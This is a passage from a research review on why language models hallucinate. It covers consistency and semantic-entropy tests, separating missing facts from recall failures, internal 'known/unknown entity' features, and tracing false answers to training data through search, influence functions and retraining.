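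This limits what a repeated answer can prove. Suppose every learned falsehood comes back ten times out of ten, an assumption that favors the test, and 43% of fabrications do too. Among 100 learned falsehoods and 300 fabrications, the test would find 229 stable errors, 129 of them fabrications. The real proportions are unknown, and models may repeat package names unusually often because the names follow naming habits. Some of the names may also come from private projects in the training data. Still, a wrong answer that never changes is weak evidence of a falsehood in the data.

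Post-training can also make answers more stable. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers per question on a set of TruthfulQA questions and counted how often all ten fell into one group. This happened on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the post-trained version. Semantic entropy is zero on these questions, whether the answer is right or wrong.

In a separate comparison of training stages, Liu traced most of the narrowing to preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better-rated of two answers. The share of questions whose answers formed a single group was 0% before post-training, 1.5% after the model had learned from example answers and 4.0% after preference training. Another model with a different training recipe reached only 0.5%, so the narrowing is not inevitable. In Qwen3, preference training probably concentrated the model's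 choices on answers it could already give. Preference training is not mainly a way of teaching facts, and it seems unlikely to have added enough new falsehoods to explain the change.

Ganesh and colleagues asked two versions of Llama3-8B which drug to give a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. The base model changed its answer when they shuffled the options, but the post-trained version chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy, every time. Someone who tested only the post-trained version might suspect a falsehood in the pretraining data, although both versions come from the same pretraining.

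A model can keep choosing option "C" because it favours that position, without having a stable view about what the option says. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options of 48 difficult multiple-choice science questions and sampled 50 answers for each order. GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer had the same content across orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%.

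### Learned falsehoods that vary

If the training data contained both the travel guide's 1913 and the town history's 1931, the model may have learned both dates. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes an idealised model that reproduces the frequencies in its data. If a mathematical problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a false one, this model gives each solution a probability of 0.5. For the bridge, it would answer "1913" about half the time, and five answers of each kind would give an entropy of 0.69 nats. A tester would probably take this for guessing, but the false date would come from the training data.

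Real models do not simply match frequencies, and the paper notes that models trained on contradictory data tend to prefer the correct answer. Experiments with controlled data could measure how often they still give the false one. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes a suitable dataset of synthetic biographies for 2,000 people, 1,000 of whom also have a second, contradictory biography. Repeatedly asking a model trained on this dataset about the disputed details would show how much a learned falsehood varies across answers.

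The cause of an error and its stability can therefore combine in four ways:

| | Answers vary | Answers stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Fabrication** | "1924", "1938", "1907": the model has no date and several seem plausible | "1924" every time: the model has a default guess, or post-training narrowed its answers |
| **Learned falsehood** | "1913" and "1931": the data contained both dates | "1913" every time: the false date dominated the data |

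The consistency test works as intended in the top left and bottom right cells. In the other two it indicates the wrong cause, so anyone who matches the remedy to the cause will choose the wrong remedy.

### Newer models repeat more of their mistakes

Small models still often behave as the test expects. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters had to choose the most sensible ending to a short text. It chose D with almost complete certainty, as measured by the probabilities of its words. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits, or 1.33 nats. The correct answer was B. (If D had been almost certain under the same settings, the samples would nearly all have been D, so the two measurements probably used different ones.)

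Asking the same question many times exposes a smaller share of errors in larger models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same wrong meaning as the model's most likely answer. As model size increased, errors that varied across samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors.

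Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the errors that varied and between 0.36 and 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The second result almost follows from the definition, because identical answers have no entropy. Tan and colleagues also sampled at temperature 0.5, which makes agreement more likely than the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used. Temperature can have a large effect. In Liu's experiments, 62% of questions produced a single group at 0.3 and 38% did at 1.5. A claim that a model "always" gives an answer is therefore hard to interpret without the sampling settings.

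Later models show the same pattern. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave models the same LSAT, an American law school admission test, five times. GPT-5 got 97.4% of the 77 questions right, and the leading models gave the same few wrong answers in all five attempts. On a larger set of practice questions, small models gave five identical answers only 35 to 45% of the time. The LSAT tests reading and reasoning more than factual knowledge, so many of these stable errors probably come from flawed reasoning, a cause missing from the table above.

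Agreement was a less reliable sign of truth in Ding's results for difficult science questions. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. In a smaller check with ten samples per question, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same level of agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The questions had only four options, which makes agreement more likely, and Ding notes that a few may have had incorrect answer keys.

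The greater stability comes partly from reasoning before answering. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning users can switch on or off. For each question that a model got wrong at least twice, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of its wrong answers matched. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, switching reasoning on raised this chance from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger one. The chance rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks.

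This evidence is unusually clean because the models had the same weights with reasoning on and off. Any falsehoods they had learned were present in both conditions, so learned falsehoods alone cannot explain why the errors became more consistent. Reasoning also made errors rarer. Althoubi tested mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and the effect may be smaller for simple factual questions that leave little to reason about.

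### What a second test has to add

Scattered answers are still a useful warning. Whatever the cause, a user should not rely on any one of them, and a developer can program a system to abstain or search when the entropy is high. But scatter does not prove that the model lacks the fact. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that high semantic entropy indicates uncertainty without identifying its cause. A model that has stored 1931 but often fails to recall it can also give scattered answers, so finding out whether the fact is in the weights requires a separate test. Rewording the question, as Kim and colleagues do, can help the model recall a stored fact.

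The first step with a stable answer is to check it against a reliable source, since most stable answers may be correct. If the answer is false, asking another model can help reveal the error. Tan and colleagues found that where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. They used this difference to improve a detector based on a model's internal activity, adding the activity of a second model given the same answer. The detector's score on Llama3.1-8B's self-consistent science errors rose from 0.73 to 0.83, even though they had trained it on a different set of questions.

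A second model's errors are not independent of the first's, though, because developers train both on much of the same text. Ding found 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. They chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as often as chance would predict. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found 104 package names that five models from four companies all invented.

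Churilov suggests two explanations for these shared names. Tutorials and forum posts may call a real package by an informal name, which all five models then learned. Or the models may have extended a naming convention to packages that do not follow it. The first would be close to a learned falsehood, and the second would be a fabrication. Because both produce the same name, asking more times or asking more models would not tell them apart. Someone would have to look for the name in the training data.

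## How can a missing fact be told from one the model cannot recall?

Researchers cannot look up a date directly in a model's weights, so they infer what the model has stored from its internal activity while it processes a question, or from its answers under different conditions. For example, a model that answers "1924" when asked about the Velmore Bridge might give the correct year, 1931, if someone rewords the question, shows it part of the town history, or lets it reason before answering.

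Ordinary questions don't guarantee that a model lacks the answer, so the surest gaps are those researchers build into their questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) compiled 3,000 questions, three-quarters of them about invented things, events after a model's cutoff, or values deliberately left out of a supplied document. The rest concern obscure true facts, and the researchers expect models not to know these but do not guarantee it. The 14 models in the main analysis faced the same gaps, but their scores for holding back and for realistic confidence ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 out of 1.

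### Rewording the question

Kim and colleagues count a fact as accessible if at least one equivalent way of asking for it produces the right answer. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each question, checked that these added no hints, and combined them with three instructions to give only a short answer and five decoding settings, such as different temperatures. They call an error recoverable, or a "semantic illusion", if at least one of these variants corrects it, and unrecoverable, or a "confabulation", if the model stays confidently wrong under all of them. Answers that express uncertainty form a third class.

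The full set has 450 combinations per question, but running them all is unnecessary. About ten paraphrases give nearly the same labels as thirty, with agreement of about 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Testing more variants can reclassify an unrecoverable error as recoverable but never the reverse, so the measured unrecoverable share is an upper bound on the share that no rewording can recover.

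The main experiments used trivia and other short factual questions and two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. In a second round, Kim and colleagues added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. With ten paraphrases, the errors divided as follows:

| | Recoverable | Unrecoverable | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
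| With an added invitation to say "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The second row supports the earlier point that a gap does not have to produce a fabrication. The invitation supplied no facts and did not change the weights, yet almost all the unrecoverable errors moved into the uncertainty column. This doesn't show that the models had learned to abstain, because a single "I don't know" among all the variants is enough to move an error there, even if the model answers "1924" nearly every time.

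The first row suggests that most of the errors concerned facts the models had stored. I am cautious about the exact figure, because an error counts as recoverable after just one correct answer, and some correct answers are lucky guesses.

For the median recoverable question, Gemma answered correctly on only 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%, about the rate expected from guessing at random among six to eight plausible names. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not, on average, make the correct answer more probable, which rules out accidental hints but not lucky guesses. The test may also misclassify some stored facts as "unrecoverable", because its instructions demand a bare answer and leave the model no room to reason.

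Kim and colleagues then tried 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Methods that rely on a model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged and only 4% of the unrecoverable ones. Methods that add outside knowledge did better but still corrected only about 20% of the unrecoverable errors they flagged.

The 20% is a poor guide to what happens when a search engine finds the right page, although it appears to count against the fourth step of the argument, that supplying correct information will stop fabrication. The group contained just three methods. One comes from a study of knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights, and another transfers evidence from a larger model to a smaller one. Kim and colleagues conclude that the important factor is whether a method provides the missing knowledge.

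Researchers often skip the rewording test. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers, of which 15% concluded that a model needed outside knowledge. Roughly three-quarters of those papers had not checked whether the error persisted when the wording, instruction or decoding setting changed.

### Recreating the passage the model learned from

A model may fail every rewording and still have the fact, if what it needs is the context in which it learned it. Calderon and colleagues tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training data. Each fact links two things, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk club. Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI gave eight answers to every question, and a model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. Two definitions carry the whole study:

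- A model has *encoded* a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks that recreate the original passage. In the first, it reads the article up to the words just before the answer and continues the text. In the second, it reads the same text with a question in place of the final sentence.
- A model *knows* a fact if it passes all four of a set of questions asked without the passage. Two ask in the original direction (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?).

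Calderon and colleagues measured encoding without "thinking", their word for reasoning before the answer, because a model might reason its way to a fact it had never stored. They measured knowledge both with and without thinking. A fact that a model has encoded but does not know, even with thinking, is a recall failure.

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They still failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without thinking, and 11 to 12% with thinking. Recall failures accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors and a larger share of stronger models' errors.

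Smaller models are missing more facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded and could not work out fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Over the same range, recall failures became more common, peaking at 33% of facts with thinking and 40% without. Finding that a small model lacks a fact is therefore little help in explaining why a large one gets it wrong.

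Researchers usually assumed that models had not stored rare facts, so these facts have long looked like the clearest case for retrieval. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. But of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare ones, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

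Similarly, when a question is reversed, models can recognise an answer that they could not produce. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. But when the models could choose from a list of options, the reversed questions were no harder, and nine of the thirteen models did better on them.

### How thinking recovers a stored fact

With thinking, reasoning models recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of those they had not encoded. It is surprising at first that reasoning helps, since none of these facts requires a chain of deductions.

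Calderon and colleagues found that models gave the correct answer more consistently when they thought first. This is evidence against the explanation that thinking helps by making answers more varied, so that more of them are correct by luck. The models may instead have worked the answers out from other facts. This is harder to rule out, because a model that has not encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. Calderon and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that thinking helps a model recall what it has stored, much as a person with a name on the tip of their tongue may find it by going over related things.

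Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which nearly closed the gap between the two question types.

### How far the Wikipedia results go

The gap between encoded and known facts comes partly from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at one of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model succeeds at four out of four. A user who only wants to know where Oasis first played would not notice that a model fails the reversed question, so the failure rate for that user is lower than a quarter to a third. The passage may also help a model narrow down an answer it has not stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by selecting facts that the preceding text does not reveal.

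Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia is also a favourable case. Even its least-visited pages are public, carefully written and likely to be in the training data. The figure of 95 to 98% does not cover a company's internal files, last week's news or a birthday that appeared once on a forum. A model may well have nothing to recall about these, and the theory about facts seen only once still applies to them.

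Two findings relevant to the rewording test seem to conflict, but both can be true. Kim and colleagues found that rewording could correct most errors. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests comparing questions worded closely after Wikipedia with more natural versions. If a new wording fixes as many answers as it breaks, the overall results stay the same. Kim and colleagues also tried many wordings and needed only one to produce the correct answer.

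### Facts that a model has and still gets wrong

The two tests so far start from a wrong answer and look for hidden knowledge. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, instead started with questions that a model could reliably answer and looked for ordinary prompts that made it fail.

Researchers asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times, taking the most probable answer once and adding some randomness the other five times. They counted a model as knowing a fact if all six answers were correct and as lacking it if none were, and set aside the few questions in between, at most about 5%. They then asked the questions again with a different introduction, such as a request for accuracy, a hesitant user's message or a story about two students taking a test.

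Between 3 and 14% of the answers that had been right six times out of six became wrong. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". Retrieval could correct such an error, but the model could already give the right answer without a document.

To check how they had sorted the errors, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it answers. They calculated the pattern from the average difference in activity between correct and wrong answers. Steering adds no outside facts, so it should help only where the model already has the answer. It corrected about 13 to 21% of the errors on facts the models had, and about 5 to 7% of the errors on facts they seemed to lack.

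The difference supports distinguishing the two groups, but steering is little help in classifying a single error because it left most errors of both kinds uncorrected. The 5 to 7% may also include facts that the models had stored. Simhi and colleagues did not reword the questions before deciding that a model lacked a fact, and six failures on one wording are weak evidence that it did.

HACK also sorts errors by certainty, measured by the probability of the answer's first word, that word's lead over the runner-up, and semantic entropy. Between 9 and 43% of the errors on known facts had high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. A model can therefore be confidently wrong about a fact that its weights store correctly, which is another cause of stable wrong answers besides learned falsehoods and default guesses. Where the model lacks the fact, HACK does not distinguish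 a memorised falsehood from a confident invention, because both count as certain errors without knowledge.

### Signals inside the model

A test of internal activity could in principle show that a model lacks a fact before it answers. *LLM Hallucination Reasoning with Zero-shot Knowledge Test* (Lee, Hsu and Chen, 2024) describes an early attempt, which adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name. When a model processes a text about the pika, a small mammal, it draws on what it has stored under that name. Adding noise to "pika" should therefore make words such as "rocky areas" much harder to predict. Adding noise to an invented name such as "Snakadsau" should change little, because the model has nothing stored under it.

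With a version of Llama 2 13B, the test caught 77% of the fabricated texts in one dataset and 99% in another, while a method that compares repeated answers caught 6% and 68%. Lee and colleagues concluded that the remedy is to provide outside knowledge when the model lacks it and otherwise just to generate the answer again, which is close to the argument examined here.

Later, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find specific signals for familiar and unfamiliar names. These tools break a model's internal activity into thousands of separate patterns, or features, many of which people can interpret. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

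One feature was active for known entities of all four types, including "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another was active for unknown entities, including "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On the titles of 283 songs released after the models' cutoff, the features for unknown entities were active more often and those for known entities less often, as expected if they track what the models have learned.

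Ferrando and colleagues then changed these features to test whether they affected the answers. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, even one about a well-known player. Removing it greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect on refusals overall, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

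The researchers found the features in the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. Post-training apparently taught the chat model to act on this existing signal. This fits the finding by Nguyen and colleagues that a model can detect missing information and answer anyway.

The "unknown" feature also makes later parts of the model attend less to the name, and those parts normally retrieve the stored facts about it. If the feature became active for an obscure but familiar name, it might therefore cause a recall failure as well as indicate a missing fact. Ferrando and colleagues did not test this.

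Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known entities switch that default off. These features activate for Michael Jordan but not for "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. When Anthropic activated them artificially, the model fairly consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

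The same thing can happen without interference when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The familiar name switches off the default, and the model makes up an answer. This may partly explain why models in the HALLUHARD experiment guessed more about obscure real artworks than about invented ones. It is also the main weakness of internal signals as a test for gaps, because they indicate whether a model recognises the Velmore Bridge, whereas the user needs to know whether it has stored the opening date.

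Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in another small model, Gemma 2B, that comes closer to indicating whether a particular answer is correct. It is active in texts about undisclosed or unknown information, and it separated the model's wrong answers from its correct ones with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. This makes it useful as a warning but far from reliable. It also predicts errors in general, so it does not distinguish a missing fact from one the model failed to recall.

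### When the model may not need a document

The tests can disagree about the same fact. Suppose a model completes the town history with "1931", answers "1924" to every wording of the question, and gets the year right when it reasons first. Kim and colleagues would call the error unrecoverable, and Simhi and colleagues would say that the model lacks the knowledge. Calderon and colleagues would count the date as encoded. Their test gives the strongest evidence that a fact is stored, but it requires a passage that was probably in the training data, which is unavailable for many questions.

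Even with these disagreements, the third step of the argument needs correcting. Fabrication may come from missing information, but a confident wrong answer is not enough to show that information is missing. For public, well-documented facts, recall failure is the more likely explanation in a frontier model, and letting the model think may be enough to fix it. However, thinking takes time and computing power, and it does not fix every recall failure. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice, since Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike.

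Rewording a question is more useful for detecting a recall failure than for fixing it. If only one paraphrase in six or seven produces the right answer, a user who does not already know that answer cannot tell which response to believe, and a majority vote will usually pick a wrong one.

Retrieval can help with both problems, which makes its successes harder to interpret. When a model answers correctly after reading a retrieved page, the page may have supplied a fact the model lacked or prompted it to recall one it already had. In the experiments by Calderon and colleagues, the passage stopped just before the answer, and the models could often complete it. A retrieved page about the Velmore Bridge that never mentions the opening could likewise prompt a model to recall it.

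## How can a false answer be traced to the training data?

Repeating or rewording the question cannot show whether a model that always dates the Velmore Bridge to 1913 learned the date from the travel guide or made it up. Someone has to look at the training data, where there are three grades of evidence:

- *Presence*: the false claim occurs in the data.
- *Influence*: training on the passages that contain the claim made this answer more likely.
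- *Dependence*: without those passages, the model would have answered differently.

Each grade costs more than the one before.

| Evidence | Method | What it requires | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Search the data for the claim | The training data and an index of it | Seconds per answer, once the index exists |
| Influence | Estimate how each document moved the weights | The data and the weights | At least one pass of the model over the data, or over a sample |
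| Dependence | Remove the passages and train again | The data in its original order, the training code and saved intermediate versions of the model | One or more training runs |

All three tests require the training data, which most developers keep secret. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases. For 27 of them, the developers had published the weights but given only limited access to data and code. None of these 27 met the criterion for data that outsiders could replicate, while all 14 more open releases did. A company can run any of these tests on its own models, but outsiders have to study open models, such as the OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), or search another collection and hope that it resembles the actual training data.

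### What searches of the data found

Ravichander and colleagues did both, with models from 2023 and 2024. Only OLMo came with its training data, Dolma. For the Llama models they searched C4, a large set of filtered web pages, and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they used OpenWebText, a public recreation of the training data for the much older GPT-2.

The researchers began with software packages. They had the models write Python programs to solve questions from a programming forum, then checked every imported package against Python's public registry. If the registry did not list a name, they counted it as invented and searched for it.

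| Model | Collection searched | Invented names found there |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama 2 7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama 2 13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama 2 70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama 3 8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama 3 70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

These percentages are rough. GPT-4's 52% is based on only 25 names, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 70%. The stand-in collections may also contain names the model never saw and lack names it did see, which could make the percentages too high or too low. Some of the names, such as `my_class` and `your_module`, are placeholders that would probably appear in any large collection of programming tutorials, whether or not the model learned them there.

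To find out why the names were in the data, Ravichander and colleagues read matching documents for five names from each model. Some names belonged to files that a programmer had imported from elsewhere in the same project. Others were functions or classes inside another package, deprecated packages, or real packages that the registry lists under a different name. Some came from programs in other languages.

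Most of these names were correct where they appeared in the training data, and some may not even have been errors in the model's answer. The registry lists Django REST framework, a popular web toolkit, as `djangorestframework`, but programmers import it as `rest_framework`, which is among the "invented" names from two of the Llama models. A developer probably couldn't remove such names from the training data without deleting working code.

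Invented meetings gave the opposite result. The researchers had asked models about famous meetings between people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. They took 100 invented meetings from each of three models and looked for any document that mentioned both people. They found almost none, even though a document counted whether or not it claimed that the two had met. This supports the first step of the argument, that fabrication does not come from false statements in the data.

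In another task, models had to say whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The correct answer was always no, but models often named a senator and gave the wrong college. The senator's Wikipedia article, with the correct college, was often in the training data. In those cases, the models had failed to store or recall the fact, and neither problem calls for cleaning the data.

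A search of the training data can also find the words in a false statement without finding the statement itself. When models simplified a text and wrongly added something, 65% of the 49 added terms that the researchers could check occurred in the pretraining data. But when the researchers read ten relevant documents for each added fact in OLMo's summaries, they found no evidence of the false statements.

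### Matching an answer word for word

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a public tool that searches all the training data of several OLMo models, about 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It is fast because Ai2 sorted the data in advance. Imagine a list with one entry for every position in the data, each entry running from that position onwards, in alphabetical order. The tool can then find any phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps. For each answer, it does the following:

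1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data.
2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, favouring long stretches with rare words.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them with BM25, a standard formula for keyword matching.

Tracing an answer takes 4.46 seconds on average, on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast disk. GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant, and 55% of those in the top five.

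OLMoTrace has traced at least one false answer convincingly. OLMo 2 13B gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) reports that OLMoTrace found the false date in post-training examples, and that Ai2 removed all such dates from the post-training data of the larger 32B model. Jiacheng Liu, who led the work, also told GeekWire that some documents "just contain wrong things" that misled the model.

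In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) asked Olmo 3 32B Think for a conference biography of himself. The model's reasoning included the false claims that he co-founded the company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. A search of the training data for matching wording returned documents that had nothing to do with Willison. One was about a man named Matt Hall and shared only the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in". The model seems to have fabricated these claims, but a search for exact wording cannot rule out a page that makes the same claims in other words.

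*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this weakness on computer code. It reports that OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but that renaming the variables and functions made it ineffective on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Each new name interrupts the match, and the short pieces that remain occur in many unrelated programs.

One way around the problem is to ignore wording and count how often two names occur together. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) gives the example of a false claim that the actress Jennifer Coolidge appears in the film *Grown Ups*. The actress and the film never occurred together in the corpus that was searched, and neither did the town of Ronkonkoma and a wrong ZIP code that a model had given for it. A count of zero is good evidence that the corpus does not contain the claim, but a positive count is much weaker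 evidence that it does, because a page may mention the actress and the film only to say that she is not in it.

Liu and colleagues themselves warn against reading OLMoTrace's matches as causes, or even as support for the answer.

### Estimating influence

Influence functions try to measure the effect of a document on an answer without retraining the model. They rely on the gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the model's prediction error on a text would change if each weight changed slightly. In simplified form,

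influence = g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

where g is the gradient and H (the Hessian) describes how the gradients themselves change as the weights move. Suppose a model had just two weights and we ignored H. If the gradient for the answer "1913" is (3, 1) and the gradient for the travel guide is (2, 1), the influence is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. Learning from the guide pushed the weights towards "1913". A page with the gradient (−1, 2) scores −1, so it pushed slightly the other way.

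The formula is meant to predict what would happen if developers removed one document and retrained the model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* why it may not. The mathematics assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the error, which is rarely true of language models. Calculating H exactly also takes far too much computation, so every practical method approximates it. And removing one document at a time can miss the effect of a group. If forty websites copied the travel guide, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the model learned the date from all of them together.

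In early tests, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed relatively poorly across various tasks, and suggested that earlier successes came more from the choice of case studies than from accurate calculation. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied a refined method to a model with 8 billion parameters and more than 160 billion tokens of data. The method was best at finding documents that affected the model's predictions, but BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Many of the influential documents only reinforced a general expectation, such as which names are common. In larger models, the influential documents were more likely to state the fact.

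Sindlinger and colleagues tested three methods on facts whose source they could control. They trained small models with and without the text that supported certain facts, and kept the facts that only the model with the text had learned. An accurate method should trace these facts back to the removed text. But at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and only 26% did for models trained on Wikipedia. One method often gave high scores to fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The 35% somewhat understates the methods' accuracy, because the researchers had also removed many sentences that mentioned only one half, and these did not count as hits.

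Tracing is even harder when many documents state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so the model could only have learned the answer from the documents stating that fact. With one document per fact, the method TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With fifty differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents that resembled the question, TRAK found almost none of the right ones. Keyword search did well in every test, partly because the functions had unusual names.

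Data cleaning should target falsehoods that many websites repeat, but these results suggest that standard influence methods are worst at finding them. Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the factor 1 − p in the usual gradient for each word, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If the model has learned "1913" so well that p is 0.99, the factor is 0.01, and the one word that matters counts for almost nothing compared with the rest of the page. Dropping the factor and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, but this was on fine-tuned models with artificial facts.

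The amount of computation required is a further obstacle. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating their experiments, including the training, would take about 730 hours on one graphics processor. They scored only a sample of their largest dataset, which had 5.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what OLMoTrace searches.

### Removing the text and training again

Retraining a model without certain documents directly tests whether an answer depends on them. So far researchers have mostly used retraining to trace true facts, which are easier to check than false ones, but the method is the same for both.

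In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated short stretches of OLMo 2's pretraining from saved early versions of the model, using altered data. They chose facts that the model had first learned during such a stretch, and replaced every document in it that mentioned both halves of a fact, which was less than 5% of the documents. Accuracy fell, but it remained 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned either half, which was 17 to 44% of the documents, the model no longer learned the facts.

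The model had also been trained on earlier data that may have contained the same facts, so this result does not prove that it inferred them from scattered clues. Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this problem by training their models from scratch. Their Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its data supported. They then removed the supporting text and trained a new model, which got 261 of these facts wrong, roughly 40%, and the rest right. Some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, since the models chose from lists of possible answers and frequently mentioned places such as France stayed in the text.

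*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found similar results in Persian. Deleting the training sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact did not reliably remove the fact from the model. Deleting all text about the subject lowered accuracy, while deleting a similar amount of random text barely changed it.

These results also weaken the inference that a model fabricated any claim missing from its training data. A model can produce a claim that no single passage in its data states, perhaps by combining several passages. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that their search could miss facts that the data only implies.

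Training is also noisy. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated the same stretch of training with the same data, so they ran each fact-learning experiment with subject and object pairs five times. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) controls for this noise by training three models. Two start from the same base and are trained on the same text, except that some capital cities are false in one version. The third is trained on the true version with a different random seed, to measure how much two models trained on the true text differ.

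### When the data holds both dates

Suppose that the training data contains forty pages that date the Velmore Bridge to 1913 and ten that correctly give 1931. In 100 attempts, the model answers "1913" 80 times. A search finds both sets of pages, and under the classification by Ravichander and colleagues the error is both Type A (the correct fact was there) and Type B (so was the false one). Now suppose that a developer removes the forty false pages and trains the model again. Here are three possible results, with invented numbers:

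| | "1913" | "1931" | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| The true date takes over | 2 | 90 | 8 |
| Guesses take over | 2 | 12 | 86 |
| Almost nothing changes | 78 | 13 | 9 |

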